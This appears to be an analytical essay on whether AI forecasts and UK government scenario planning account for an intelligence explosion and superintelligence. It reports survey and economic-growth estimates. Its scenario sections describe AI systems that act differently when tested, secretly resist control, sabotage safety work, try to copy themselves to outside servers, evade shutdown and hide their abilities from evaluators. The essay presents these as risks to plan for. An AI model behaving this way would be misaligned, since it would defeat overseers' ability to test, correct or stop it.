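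The evidence suggests a smaller gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Studies had not clearly shown by then that AI made engineers faster, and an influential one found that it slowed them down. In 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, so the loop is only a little over half as strong as it needs to be.

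The answer depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve, and Cunningham and colleagues list estimates that range from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year. Putting these into their formula, and keeping their assumption that research effort triples each year, gives the following strengths:

| Annual gain in efficiency | Loop strength if AI makes staff 4 times as productive | Loop strength if AI makes staff twice as productive |
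| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5-fold | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 2.5-fold | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 3-fold | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 10-fold | 1.18 | 0.59 |

One of the eight combinations exceeds 1, so the estimate isn't secure, but it is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of only 1.4-fold to 2-fold. Research also needs inputs other than labour. If labour makes up a third of research effort, as one estimate of spending on model training suggests, quadrupling it while everything else stays fixed raises research effort only about 1.6-fold, or 3 percent per point. At that rate, the loop stays well below 1 even if efficiency rises 10-fold a year.

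Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining therefore looks sound, but it is much less reassuring about 2027 or 2028. The 9 percent gain per point is an average, and the gain is probably rising. If the last 8 of the 16 points had produced the entire fourfold gain, each would have added about 19 percent, which is above the threshold.

Other results support the same conclusion. In a test by Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, Claude models from 2025 made better decisions about AI research than human researchers half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026. Recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but they still fail most complex debugging problems. The companies that build these systems produced much of this evidence, and outsiders can't easily check it.

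OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The increase is hard to interpret, partly because it started from a tiny base of at most 1 percent. It suggests that OpenAI finds AI increasingly useful for research, but it also means that research effort may be growing faster than the calculation assumes. If algorithms haven't improved correspondingly faster, the return to research is lower than 1 and the loop is weaker.

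An acceleration that can't sustain itself could still produce superintelligence, because AI companies aren't holding their staff, chips or budgets fixed. AI progress was also already fast before AI could do much of the research. The calculation is evidence against a runaway loop in 2026, but not against continued rapid progress.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasters have mostly given probabilities for steps towards superintelligence. The first three rows below come from forecasts that Cunningham and colleagues cite, and the last three from Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*:

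| Forecaster | What would happen | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters, August 2025 | Effective computing power grows at three times its previous rate by 2029 | 8% |
| Experts, August 2025 | The same | 20% |
| Jack Clark, May 2026 | AI could build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028 | 60% |
| Forethought | Better software alone sustains acceleration, if AI research is automated | about 50% |
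| Forethought | Better chip technology alone does so | about 65% |
| Forethought | Greater chip production alone does so | about 80% |

These figures conflict less than they seem to, because they are for different events. The superforecasters and experts were considering a measurable speed-up, in which three years' worth of growth in effective computing power happens every year. Clark's forecast requires only that an AI be able to build a successor, and a company could have such a system without letting it work unsupervised or getting much faster progress from it. Forethought's figures assume that AI research has been automated, so they don't include the chance of that happening.

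Multiplying Clark's 60 percent by Forethought's 50 percent gives a 30 percent chance that AI becomes able to build its own successor by the end of 2028 and that software improvements could then sustain an acceleration. This calculation combines two different sets of beliefs and assumes that a system able to build its successor counts as automated research. Even then, the acceleration might start later, or stop before AI far exceeded people. Someone who gives automation by that date a 10 percent chance, and sustained acceleration a 10 percent chance of following, gets 1 percent.

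None of these forecasts deserves much confidence. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which might make him better informed or more inclined to believe that its technology will be transformative. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament badly underestimated progress in AI.

### Is any estimate low enough?

In the previous section's example, a forecaster could safely leave superintelligence out of an estimate of catastrophe by 2050 if it had less than a 0.25 percent chance of arriving. A chance that low is hard to defend even if the forecaster accepts the superforecasters' 8 percent chance of a tripling in the speed of AI progress. The forecaster would have to think that such a speed-up would lead to superintelligence only about 3 percent of the time, and that there is almost no chance of superintelligence by another route or of a speed-up that begins after 2029.

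Thorstad might go that low, but "very low credence" isn't a number. If it means one in a thousand, leaving superintelligence out of that example barely changes the probability, but at one in a hundred, the forecast omits more than a quarter of the risk. Anyone relying on his argument would also have to explain why slower progress won't reach superintelligence by 2050.

The view that AI is a normal technology offers another possible reason to leave out superintelligence. Even if superintelligence arrives, it may add little danger if people and institutions have time to adapt. This argument is about how harmful superintelligence would be, and it is weakest when a company uses an AI system internally before anyone else has had time to adapt.

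Leaving out superintelligence is easier to defend in a short-term forecast. Someone who accepts Cunningham and colleagues' calculation can reasonably leave it out of a forecast of next year's unemployment, since the loop doesn't yet seem self-sustaining and the wider economy is slow to adopt AI. But anyone who agrees with Clark would need a further argument to leave it out of a forecast for 2030.

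## Do forecasts change when people are asked about very fast progress?

People may leave superintelligence out of a forecast only because nobody asked them about it. Researchers can check this by asking for the same forecast twice, first with no conditions and then on the assumption that AI progresses very quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute did this for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, with economists from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026.

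The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy organisations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3 percent of the 4,866 invited experts finished it. The economists who finished were less experienced and more often European than those invited, so the researchers reweighted their answers.

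### Three versions of 2030

Participants read about three levels of AI ability at the end of 2030. An ability counted only if AI could do the work about as cheaply and reliably as a human professional. The main differences were:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Role of AI | "a capable assisting technology" | "an effective collaborator" | "competing with the best human minds and workers" |
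| Research | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's | Fast improvements in areas such as solar cells, but no revolutions | Years of research in days, weeks or months |
| Freelance software jobs | About half of those that take a person 8 hours | Almost all of those that take up to 5 days | Better than any human freelancer |
| Novels | Drafts that need heavy rewriting | Publishable with normal editing | Good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
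| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some modern homes, slower than most people | Do it in any US home, as fast as most people | Do the dishes and fix the plumbing in any home in the world, faster than most people |

The rapid scenario describes AGI by most definitions, but not superintelligence. In it, AI outperforms everyone at some jobs, but it only matches "highly competent CEOs" at running companies and the best human authors at writing novels.

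The scenario comes closer to an intelligence explosion. Its autonomous researchers would cause one, as Chan and colleagues define it, if they were as good at AI research as at everything else. But the description ends in 2030, so participants had to work out for themselves what might happen next.

Participants gave the probability that a panel of experts in 2030 would most often choose each scenario as the best match for the real world. If superintelligence had arrived by then, the panel would presumably choose "rapid", so the probability of the rapid scenario covers superintelligence too. But someone forecasting growth in the rapid scenario would probably picture the world the scenario describes, not one far beyond it.

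### High expectations for AI, ordinary growth

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent chance, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. The averages for the rapid scenario were 13 percent among superforecasters, 16 percent among AI experts and 18 percent among the public. These were the median forecasts for the US economy:

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
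| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDP growth per year, 2025–29 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| The same, if progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| GDP growth per year, 2045–49 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| The same, if progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Labour force participation, 2030 | 61% | 61% | 62% | 62% |
| The same, if progress is rapid | 59% | 60% | 59% | 61% |
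| Labour force participation, 2050 | 58% | 60% | 58% | 60% |
| The same, if progress is rapid | 55% | 54% | 55% | 58% |

Labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6 percent in January 2025. Growth had averaged 2.4 percent a year over the previous five years.

Forecasts change surprisingly little when people assume very fast progress. An extra 0.8 percentage points of growth a year would make the economy about 4 percent larger after five years, far less than the 32 percent in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario.

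Economists expected growth to stay close to its recent rate, which is consistent with the 61 percent chance they gave to at least moderate progress. Their median growth forecasts for 2025–29 were 2.0 percent in the slow scenario, 2.6 percent in the moderate one and 3.3 percent in the rapid one. Weighting these by the average probabilities gives 0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3, or about 2.5 percent, the same as their unconditional forecast. This doesn't explain why they expected so little growth even from rapid progress.

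### Slow adoption

Economists most often explained their forecasts by saying that new technology spreads slowly. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity noticeably. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars.

This convincingly explains the forecasts for 2025–29. The growth question covers the five years up to the beginning of 2030, while the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030. AI might therefore reach the rapid scenario's level only after the growth period is over, in which case even instant adoption wouldn't affect the answer.

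Slow adoption is a much weaker explanation of the forecasts for 2045–49. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expected generative AI to assist with 24 percent of work hours in 2030 and 62 percent in 2050. Yet the median growth forecast rose only from 3.3 to 3.5 percent.

One economist in the survey expected AI to affect growth most while firms were adopting it, and less once most of them had. Nobody gave a growth forecast for 2030 to 2044, so a boom that began and ended in the 2030s wouldn't appear in the table.

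But a large boom should have left people much richer by 2050. Economists' median forecast for the typical household's income in 2050, after inflation, was $100,000 in the rapid scenario and about $92,000 in the slow one, a difference of only 9 percent. The rich might receive most of the gains, since economists expected the wealthiest tenth of households to own 80 percent of all wealth in the rapid scenario, compared with 75 percent in their unconditional forecast. Even so, these answers don't suggest that the typical economist expected an enormous boom between the two periods. Many seem to think that bottlenecks or political problems would limit growth for decades, even with AI that can do most jobs.

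### What the medians hide

Assuming rapid progress, about 23 percent of economists forecast growth of at least 5 percent a year for 2025–29. Under the same assumption, their median forecast for labour force participation in 2050 was 47 percent, compared with 58 percent for the other economists.

Superforecasters were even more divided. The ten who expected such fast growth had a median forecast of 30 percent participation in 2050, and the 22 who didn't had a median of 59 percent. The table's figure of 55 percent doesn't show that almost a third of superforecasters expected most adults to leave the labour force.

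Some participants also saw a risk of disaster that the medians don't show. The researchers told them to enter −100 percent growth if human economic activity might cease. One superforecaster entered that figure for the 10th percentile, and put the chance of human extinction at 40 percent if AGI is developed. An economist who forecast an unremarkable 3.5 percent growth for 2025–29 thought there was at least a 10 percent risk of catastrophe by 2050.

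The researchers also combined each group's forecasts into a single distribution. Both distributions include a small chance of very fast growth that the medians don't show. If progress is rapid, the economists' distribution gives a 5 percent chance that growth in 2045–49 will exceed 10 percent a year, and the AI experts' gives about 10 percent. When rapid progress isn't assumed, the chances are only 0.9 and 1.4 percent.

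The tails may be thin partly because of how the researchers built these distributions. Participants gave only their 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, and the researchers fitted a normal distribution, which has thin tails, to each person's growth forecasts. Someone who gave an intelligence explosion less than a 10 percent chance had almost no way to show it.

Suppose a participant thinks there is a 5 percent chance of an explosion that raises growth to 30 percent a year. If there is no explosion, their forecast is a normal distribution with a median of 2.5 percent and a 90th percentile of 4 percent. Their overall median is then about 2.6 percent and their 90th percentile about 4.4 percent, almost the same as for someone who rules out an explosion. A normal distribution fitted to those two answers would give practically no chance of growth above 10 percent, although the participant thinks the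 chance is 5 percent. It would also have a mean of about 2.6 percent, while the mean of the participant's actual forecast is about 3.9 percent.

Participants also gave percentiles for growth in the rapid scenario, which provide a little evidence of how likely they thought an explosion was. If the rapid scenario has a 14 percent chance, an explosion with a 5 percent chance overall could have a chance of more than 30 percent within that scenario. Someone who believed that would have to give a very high 90th percentile for growth in the rapid scenario. Economists' median answer for that percentile was 7 percent growth in 2045–49, although a quarter of them said 10 percent or more. So most economists in the survey probably thought an explosion was unlikely, even assuming rapid progress.

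### Do people disagree about AI or about the economy?

Cunningham has argued that forecasters disagree mainly about how good AI will get, not about what very capable AI would do to the economy. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this by splitting the variation in economists' forecasts into four parts. For GDP growth in 2025–29, the shares were:

| Source of variation | Share |
| --- | --- |
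| Each person is unsure what growth would be in a given scenario | 78.7% |
| People disagree about what growth would be in a given scenario | 16.1% |
| Each person is unsure which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| People disagree about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

The researchers combined the slow and moderate scenarios for this calculation. Disagreement about the economy (16.1 percent) is about 50 times as large as disagreement about AI (0.3 percent). The researchers found a similar pattern for employment, incomes and wealth, and they conclude that Cunningham is wrong.

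The method can produce the opposite result. In the researchers' example, one imaginary forecaster gives rapid progress a 40 percent chance and expects it to bring 8 percent growth, while another gives it a 10 percent chance and expects 6 percent growth. Disagreement about AI then accounts for 11 percent of the variation, and disagreement about the economy for 3 percent.

But the result depends heavily on how much the scenarios' effects differ. A quarter of economists gave the rapid scenario a chance of 6.7 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, the gap between 6.7 and 20 percent changes expected growth by only 0.13 points. If the top scenario were an intelligence explosion that added 12 points, the same gap would change expected growth by 1.6 points, twelve times as much.

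The researchers also capped growth forecasts at 10 percent to prevent a few extreme answers from dominating the variation. This is reasonable in a small sample, but it limits the influence of anyone who expects explosive growth. They acknowledge that participants may have pictured different levels of AI in the same scenario, which would make some disagreement about AI look like disagreement about the economy.

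The survey is good evidence against Cunningham's claim for AI about as capable as the rapid scenario describes, but much weaker evidence about superintelligence. Cunningham was also comparing published forecasts, including some that assume AI stays roughly at its present ability and some that allow explosive growth. The survey's participants all read the same three descriptions, so they couldn't differ that widely about how capable AI would be.

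### A menu that ends too low

People who expect more progress than the highest option describes have no option that matches their view. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its scenarios may not capture the most extreme beliefs about progress. It also suggests that participants may have relied too much on the past, because the survey showed graphs of historical data next to the questions.

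The answers allow a rough test of whether the fastest scenario offered is too modest. People who think rapid progress is likely are probably also more inclined to imagine AI that goes beyond the scenario's description. If the scenario is too modest, they should expect more growth under it than other people do. Economists who gave the rapid scenario an above-median probability forecast 3.3 percent growth for 2025–29, slightly less than the 3.5 percent that the others forecast. For 2045–49 they forecast more growth than the others, 4.0 percent against 3.3 percent. Among AI experts, the above-median group forecast less growth for 2045–49 than the others, 5.0 percent against 5.4 percent.

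These differences are small and inconsistent, so they provide little evidence that the menu of scenarios lowered growth forecasts. But the test is weak, because someone can be confident that AI will reach the rapid scenario without expecting it to go beyond that.

Some participants thought about superintelligence despite the menu of scenarios. One superforecaster expected "super AGI" by 2035 and forecast 10.4 percent growth for 2045–49 in the rapid scenario. One economist thought there was a substantial chance of an AI "takeoff" between 2030 and 2050 whichever scenario came true. Participants could enter such figures in the growth questions, although the researchers asked experts to check any forecast above 30 percent in case it was a typo.

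### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month for three years. In February 2026 the panel answered a shorter version of the economic survey. The median economist on the panel gave the rapid scenario a 20 percent chance, compared with 10 percent in the main survey, and the median AI expert gave it 23 percent, compared with 15 percent.

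Their economic forecasts were close to those in the main survey. The panel's economists expected 3.0 percent growth for 2025–29 if progress is rapid, slightly below the main survey's 3.3 percent, and their unconditional forecast was again 2.5 percent. This is further evidence that higher expectations for AI don't translate into much higher growth forecasts, at least with this set of scenarios.

The panel also included 51 computer scientists, a group missing from the main survey. They expected rapid progress to have larger effects, with median forecasts of 50 percent labour force participation in 2050 and 5.0 percent growth for 2025–29, which is still far from explosive growth.

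The institute suggests that people's expectations for AI may have risen between the two surveys, or that the panel may contain different kinds of people. The second explanation looks more likely because in June 2025, before the main survey began, the panel's experts already expected, on average, that 22 percent of panelists would choose "rapid" at the end of 2030, although that question was worded differently. Nobody can check these scenario forecasts until the end of 2030.

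Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that even the slow scenario in the June question describes AI that is close to AGI. The question had no option for stagnation or modest improvement, so people who expected either had to choose a scenario with far more progress than they believed in. Bouchard feared that this would anchor everyone's expectations too high.

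Bouchard complains that the menu starts too high, which could make rapid progress look too likely. The worry about superintelligence is the opposite, that the menu ends too low and could make the effects of rapid progress look too small. Both complaints could be right, since the likelihood of rapid progress and the size of its effects are separate estimates.

Connacher Murphy, who worked on the panel's report, replied that people could choose "slow" as the best match for anything slower than the description, and "rapid" for anything faster. Some participants thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Murphy also wrote that the question wasn't designed to capture extreme possibilities, and that he wouldn't use it to inform his views about them. This is a reason for caution when using the survey as evidence about superintelligence.

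Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, argued that other survey questions allowed for very little progress, and that the answers to those didn't seem to conflict with the scenario forecasts. But he agreed that the question might have been better with a fourth option for progress slower than all three scenarios.

Bouchard is right that nobody can measure a menu's effect from answers to only one version of it. Small changes in wording can change answers a great deal. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance that AI would be able to do every task by 2047, but gave the same chance for every occupation only by 2116. The two questions differed in other ways too, so the change from "task" to "occupation" may not explain the whole 69-year gap.

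The results on optimisation problems that Cunningham and colleagues report make the claim that the slow scenario is close to AGI less persuasive, especially for software. The household robots are a better example of where the slow scenario may be too fast, since Bouchard notes that forecasters on the website Metaculus didn't expect robots that can do various chores until mid-2032.

Another problem with the June question was that it asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario, but the institute reported the answers as probabilities. Suppose someone sees a 51 percent chance of superintelligence by 2030 and a 49 percent chance of almost no progress. They would expect nearly every panelist to choose "rapid" if superintelligence arrived, and nearly none to choose it if there was almost no progress. Their best guess for the vote might be 100 percent, even though they think rapid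 progress is only 51 percent likely. The institute corrected its report in December 2025, after Bouchard and others raised the issue.

The main economic survey avoided this mistake by asking for the probability that each scenario would be the panel's most common choice. But it also told participants the experts' June answers, including the 22 percent for rapid progress. If the June menu raised those answers, some of that bias could have carried over into the economists' 14 percent.

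Moving half of the 14 percent from the rapid scenario to the slow one would lower economists' weighted average growth forecast by only about 0.1 percentage points. If they had overlooked a 2 percent chance of 15 percent growth, including it would raise the average by about 0.25 points. These are hypothetical calculations, not measurements of an actual bias, but they suggest that the fastest scenarios offered could affect the forecast more than the slowest ones, even if superintelligence is quite unlikely.

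### Testing the top of the menu

Neither survey varied its highest option, so we can't know from them whether people would have forecast more growth if offered a higher one. Researchers could test this by randomly dividing participants into two groups. One would see the three existing scenarios, and the other would also see a fourth that describes superintelligence. Everything else would stay the same, including the graphs of past growth.

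If adding "superintelligence" to the list has no effect, the second group should split the existing 14 percent between "rapid" and "superintelligence", and its unconditional growth forecast shouldn't change. A higher total for the top two scenarios, or a higher growth forecast, would mean that the extra option had influenced people. It might have reminded them of something they already believed, or made superintelligence seem more plausible just by appearing on the list.

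To tell these apart, the researchers could show a third group a fourth option at the bottom, in which AI stops improving. If that option lowers the group's forecasts by as much as the superintelligence option raises the other group's, people are probably just spreading their answers across the options they see. The researchers should also ask everyone for the probability of growth above 10 percent and above 30 percent, because a 5 percent chance of explosive growth wouldn't show up in the 90th percentile. Murphy wrote in November 2025 that the institute was already testing framing effects within the panel.

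## What happens to government and company risk assessments?

If the highest option in a survey is too low, the forecast may be too low as well. A similar limit in a risk assessment can mean that nobody examines a danger at all, because officials rarely prepare for events that don't appear in their planning documents.

The UK is a useful case because its government has described AI in 2030 twice. Officials and experts quickly put together the first set of scenarios for the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and it appears in the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025). The same office led the update, which the UK Government published in June 2026. Both sets include superintelligence, but it is less prominent in the first.

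### A wildcard in 2023

The Government Office for Science began with five important questions that were hard to answer: how capable AI would become, who would control access to it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and how well countries would cooperate. Combining two extreme answers to each question gave 32 possible futures. The office discarded the combinations that made little sense, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and interesting.

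Two of the five scored 5 out of 5 for capability. That score stood for "Initial AGI", meaning AI that could act without human input, set its own goals and improve itself.

Superintelligence was above the top of this scale, so the office listed it separately as a "wildcard". In this scenario, an AI system repeatedly improves itself, causing an intelligence explosion that produces AI that outperforms all humans at all tasks. The office considered its wildcards "possible, but not likely" by 2030. It suggested that policymakers test their plans against these shocks, and said this one might be worth considering because its effects could be so large.

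Treating superintelligence as a wildcard was reasonable, because few people expected it within seven years. But wildcards are optional, and a busy official could easily skip them. The list also included brain implants that divide society and patents that stifle innovation, which are rather different in scale from superintelligence.

The definition was also demanding. An AI system that outperformed everyone at everything except plumbing wouldn't have met it, so we can learn little from the words "not likely" about systems that fall slightly short and could be almost as dangerous. We also can't learn anything from those words about 2035.

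### Dangerous without being general

A companion paper from October 2023, the Government Office for Science's *Future risks of frontier AI*, explains why the office didn't organise its work around AGI. It argues that the risk from an AI system depends much more on what the system can do and how people use it than on how many tasks it can do as well as humans. A system that could shut down power stations would be dangerous even if it couldn't write a good novel. The experts the office consulted also disagreed about when AGI would arrive, with answers ranging from 2025 to never.

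This is a good principle, and it doesn't exclude superintelligence. The Government Office for Science lists abilities that could make an existential threat more likely, including acting autonomously, evading shutdown, cooperating with other AI systems, behaving differently during tests, and self-improvement. The office found "insufficient evidence to rule out" such a threat, although many experts thought it highly unlikely. To pose one, an AI system would have to gain some control over something like weapons or the financial system, and then defeat people's attempts to stop it.

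The office describes three ways this could happen:

- A system that can improve itself pursues its goals in a way that harms people, and nobody can correct it or switch it off.
- One company gets so far ahead that many essential services depend on its AI, which then fails in unexpected ways.
- People gradually hand over control of essential services until they can no longer manage without systems they don't understand.

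Only the first of these depends on self-improvement, so an assessor who dismissed an intelligence explosion would still have two to worry about.

A list of abilities can mislead, though, because one of them, self-improvement, can change all the others. Suppose an assessor finds that a system is mediocre at hacking, poor at deception and excellent at AI research. Scored one by one, its abilities look fairly safe. But if the system can use its research skills to build a successor, the first two scores may soon be out of date. An assessment based on capabilities covers this feedback loop only if the assessor also asks how quickly the other scores could change.

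The Government Office for Science gave *Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge*, one of the 2023 scenarios, 4 out of 5 for safety. In the scenario, a company launches what it calls an AGI. The system passes the agreed safety checks, but evaluators can't tell whether it is behaving well only because it recognises that they are testing it. Some researchers fear that it could improve its own code and start an uncontrolled development of superintelligence. Someone who read only the table of scores would have missed this danger and thought the scenario one of the safer futures.

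### The 2026 Take-Off scenario

In 2026 a version of the wildcard became one of the five main scenarios, called Take-Off. As the UK Government describes it, AI systems automate AI research and rapidly improve themselves. From 2029 the best systems outperform human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and decades of scientific breakthroughs arrive within years. This is an intelligence explosion, but it only just reaches superintelligence, because the systems have a large lead over humans only in certain fields, such as software, cybersecurity and AI research.

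The leading system has also acquired goals during training that its developers never intended and don't know about. It secretly resists human control and sabotages work that might limit its autonomy. A leaked memo suggests it tried to copy itself to an outside server. But each incident looks isolated, each fix seems to work, and the US and China are in an arms race, so the people in charge dismiss the warnings and give the system control of critical services. Humans still sign off on the most important decisions, but they almost always approve the system's recommendations, which they struggle to understand.

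Economic growth in this scenario rises only to the level of the post-war boom, which is fast but far from explosive. Unemployment rises above recession levels, and only half the people who lose their jobs to AI find new ones.

The worst harm in the Take-Off scenario comes after its end date. In a short outlook to 2040, the government writes that the AI system could use cyberattacks or dangerous science, disrupt national infrastructure or manipulate powerful people to keep or extend its power, and that "in the most extreme case, this could pose an existential threat". A department that plans only to 2030 would prepare for high unemployment, an arms race and some puzzling incidents, but could miss the outcome that makes Take-Off much worse than the other scenarios.

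The risk of losing control of AI also appears in scenarios other than Take-Off. In Open Frontier, which has the lowest capability score, operators occasionally lose control of AI systems that then gather resources and evade shutdown. This fits the office's earlier argument that a system can be dangerous without being general. In the outlook for Transformation Economy, where AI roughly matches people in 2030, full automation of AI research could suddenly produce systems that vastly outperform experts. An official who dismissed Take-Off as science fiction would still need to plan for some of its dangers, mostly in forms that are easier to notice.

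One of the government's main findings is that AI could cause "serious, potentially even existential harms, without government intervention". Both sets of scenarios leave out any new action by the UK government so that departments can test their own policies against them. The finding is therefore about what could happen if the government took no new action. The Government Office for Science had already called such inaction implausible in its first report.

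### Comparing the two sets

An annex to the 2026 report matches each new scenario with its closest predecessor. The table combines those matches with the capability scores from both reports:

| 2023 scenario | Capability | 2026 scenario | Capability | Other main changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | Slow Burn | 1 | Companies find new uses for existing AI even though progress slows |
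| AI "Wild West" | 3 | Open Frontier | 1 | More attention to the benefits of freely available AI |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | Transformation Economy | 3 | Adoption rises from 3 to 5 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | Take-Off | 5 | Safety falls from 4 to 1, and global cooperation from 2 to 1 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | Merged into Take-Off | | A new scenario, Augmented Growth (3), takes its place |

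The government had moved the whole scale upwards, so although no capability score rose and two fell, it had not necessarily become less impressed by AI. In 2026 a score of 1 describes AI that writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in cybersecurity. A score of 3, the middle of the scale, describes AI that matches an average person at most cognitive tasks. This fits the definition of AGI in both reports, and less than three years earlier AGI was at the top of the scale.

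The new scale also has a ceiling. Its highest score, 5, is for AI that outperforms experts in nearly all cognitive abilities, which is weaker than the superintelligence in the 2023 wildcard. The UK Government says that 5 isn't an absolute maximum, and that readers should interpret it relative to present-day AI and what is plausible by 2030. That is sensible for a planning exercise, but it means that nobody can compare the scores to measure how expectations have changed.

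The government says it lowered the safety score from 4 to 1 partly to reflect the scenario's themes more accurately, and partly to include material from Unpredictable Advanced AI, which already scored 1. The lower score does not reflect a measured decline in AI safety between 2023 and 2026.

Combining the two scenarios also made Take-Off harder to learn from. It is the only 2026 scenario with very fast progress and the only one with the lowest score for security. If a policy fails in Take-Off, an official can't easily tell whether it failed because AI improved too quickly or because the leading system was misaligned. A sixth scenario, in which progress takes off but AI systems do what their operators want, would help to separate these two causes. The experts consulted in 2023 thought that high capability and low safety tend to go together. They may be right, but a stress test is a good place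 to check what happens if the two don't go together.

### A danger without a probability

The 2023 report at least said that superintelligence was unlikely by 2030. The 2026 report makes a similar possibility one of its main scenarios but doesn't say how likely it is, because the UK Government put the likelihood of every scenario outside the report's scope. It argues that scenarios are for deep uncertainty, which more data or probability calculations can't resolve.

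There are good reasons not to give each scenario a probability. The scenarios overlap, and the government expects the real future to contain elements of each, so five separate probabilities wouldn't be meaningful. If the government published a figure of 3 percent for Take-Off, most departments might also ignore that scenario.

But officials will give the scenarios some weight anyway. An official who tests policies against all five and keeps the one that works in most of them is giving each scenario equal weight, while one who finds Take-Off absurd gives it no weight. The report doesn't help either of them choose weights, and two departments could use it to reach opposite decisions without realising that they disagree about the odds.

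The number of organisations that publish similar scenarios cannot replace an estimate of how likely those scenarios are. The outside experts who reviewed or advised on the 2026 set include Anton Korinek and Hamish Hobbs, whose own scenarios for the US economy and the OECD came up earlier. When the same people contribute to several exercises, the similarity of the results is weak evidence that they are right.

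### How a department narrowed the scope again

When a department applies the government's scenarios, it can omit a danger they include. The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 framework for its own planning, and the UK Government provides a summary of that work.

The department decided that the important question for the health service was how to deploy, govern and benefit from advanced AI, so it assumed that such AI would exist. It kept the Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios and dropped the two in which progress slows. This scope exclusion is the opposite of most described so far, which leave out superintelligence. If AI progress does slow, the department may have spent money preparing for systems that never arrive, and it couldn't have learned of that risk from this exercise.

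It also reinterpreted some of the government's questions. The original framework's security question was whether AI will remain controllable and act as intended, and how effectively malicious people will exploit it. The department instead asked whether "governance frameworks can manage risk without constraining competitiveness". That is a fair question for a health department, but it is about regulation and economics, and someone could answer it at length without considering an AI system that deceives its operators.

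The department did keep Take-Off, whose description includes that danger, and its staff may well have discussed it. But the topics it used to compare the scenarios were readiness, value, national control, competitiveness, and the effects on patients, staff and equality. A misaligned system would affect all of these, but none of them is about misalignment. Including a dangerous scenario is therefore only a first step, because the people who use it also need to ask about the danger.

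### Company thresholds

Governments have to imagine fast AI progress, but the companies that build AI can measure some of it and decide in advance what they will do if a measurement passes a certain level. The UK Government notes that AI systems crossed "critical thresholds" in 2025, citing Anthropic's announcement that it was activating its AI Safety Level 3 protections. Those thresholds concerned the risk of severe misuse. Anthropic and OpenAI also have thresholds for AI that automates AI research, so their assessments include the feedback loop as something to watch for.

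A big advantage of a threshold over a scenario is that people don't have to agree on a probability. Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is almost impossible and someone who expects one next year can both accept the rule "if AI doubles the speed of our research, we will tighten security", because the sceptic expects never to have to follow it.

The protection the rule provides depends on where the company sets the threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that the speed-up from AI doubles every four months. A company that acts when its research is twice as fast as it would be without AI has about nine months before research is ten times as fast. If it waits until research is eight times as fast, it has less than six weeks.

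The company also has to test often enough. If it tests every six months and AI progress becomes ten times faster, five years' worth of progress at the old speed could happen between two tests. To keep that to six months' worth, it would have to test about every 18 days. The Government Office for Science warns more generally that precautions could fall behind if risky abilities develop quickly or unexpectedly.

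Thresholds also depend on honest results, from both the AI and the company. In the Knife's Edge scenario, evaluators suspect that the system recognises their tests, and in Take-Off the system's deception makes failed fixes look successful. A misaligned system that was good at AI research would also be the most able to hide it. The Government Office for Science points out that companies benefit from making their technology look powerful, because this attracts investors. But a company whose own rules would force it to slow down has a reason to understate its AI's abilities, and outsiders usually can't see enough to check.

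Even with a perfect threshold, the public learns only whether a company has reached a certain point. It doesn't learn how likely the company is to reach that point next year, what would happen to the rest of the world afterwards, or what a competitor with a higher threshold is doing. A government that relied on company thresholds instead of its own assessment would find out about an intelligence explosion only once it was under way.

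### Does planning for superintelligence crowd out everything else?

Some people think governments should mostly leave superintelligence out of their plans because attention and money are limited. AI already helps people commit fraud, spread disinformation and attack computer systems, and it can make biased decisions about people's lives. Officials who spend time on a hypothetical superintelligence have less time for these problems.

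The Government Office for Science argued in its 2023 risk paper that focusing on unpredictable future risks at the expense of clear near-term ones "would be inefficient", and that work on today's risks is likely to be good preparation for some future ones. The paper also reported some experts' concern that nobody can independently test claims about abilities that don't exist yet.

Extreme scenarios can also lead people to demand drastic measures. In March 2023 a large group of AI experts and entrepreneurs called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Slowing AI down would give regulators time to catch up, but it would also delay medical advances and economic growth. If superintelligence isn't coming, much of that delay would be unnecessary.

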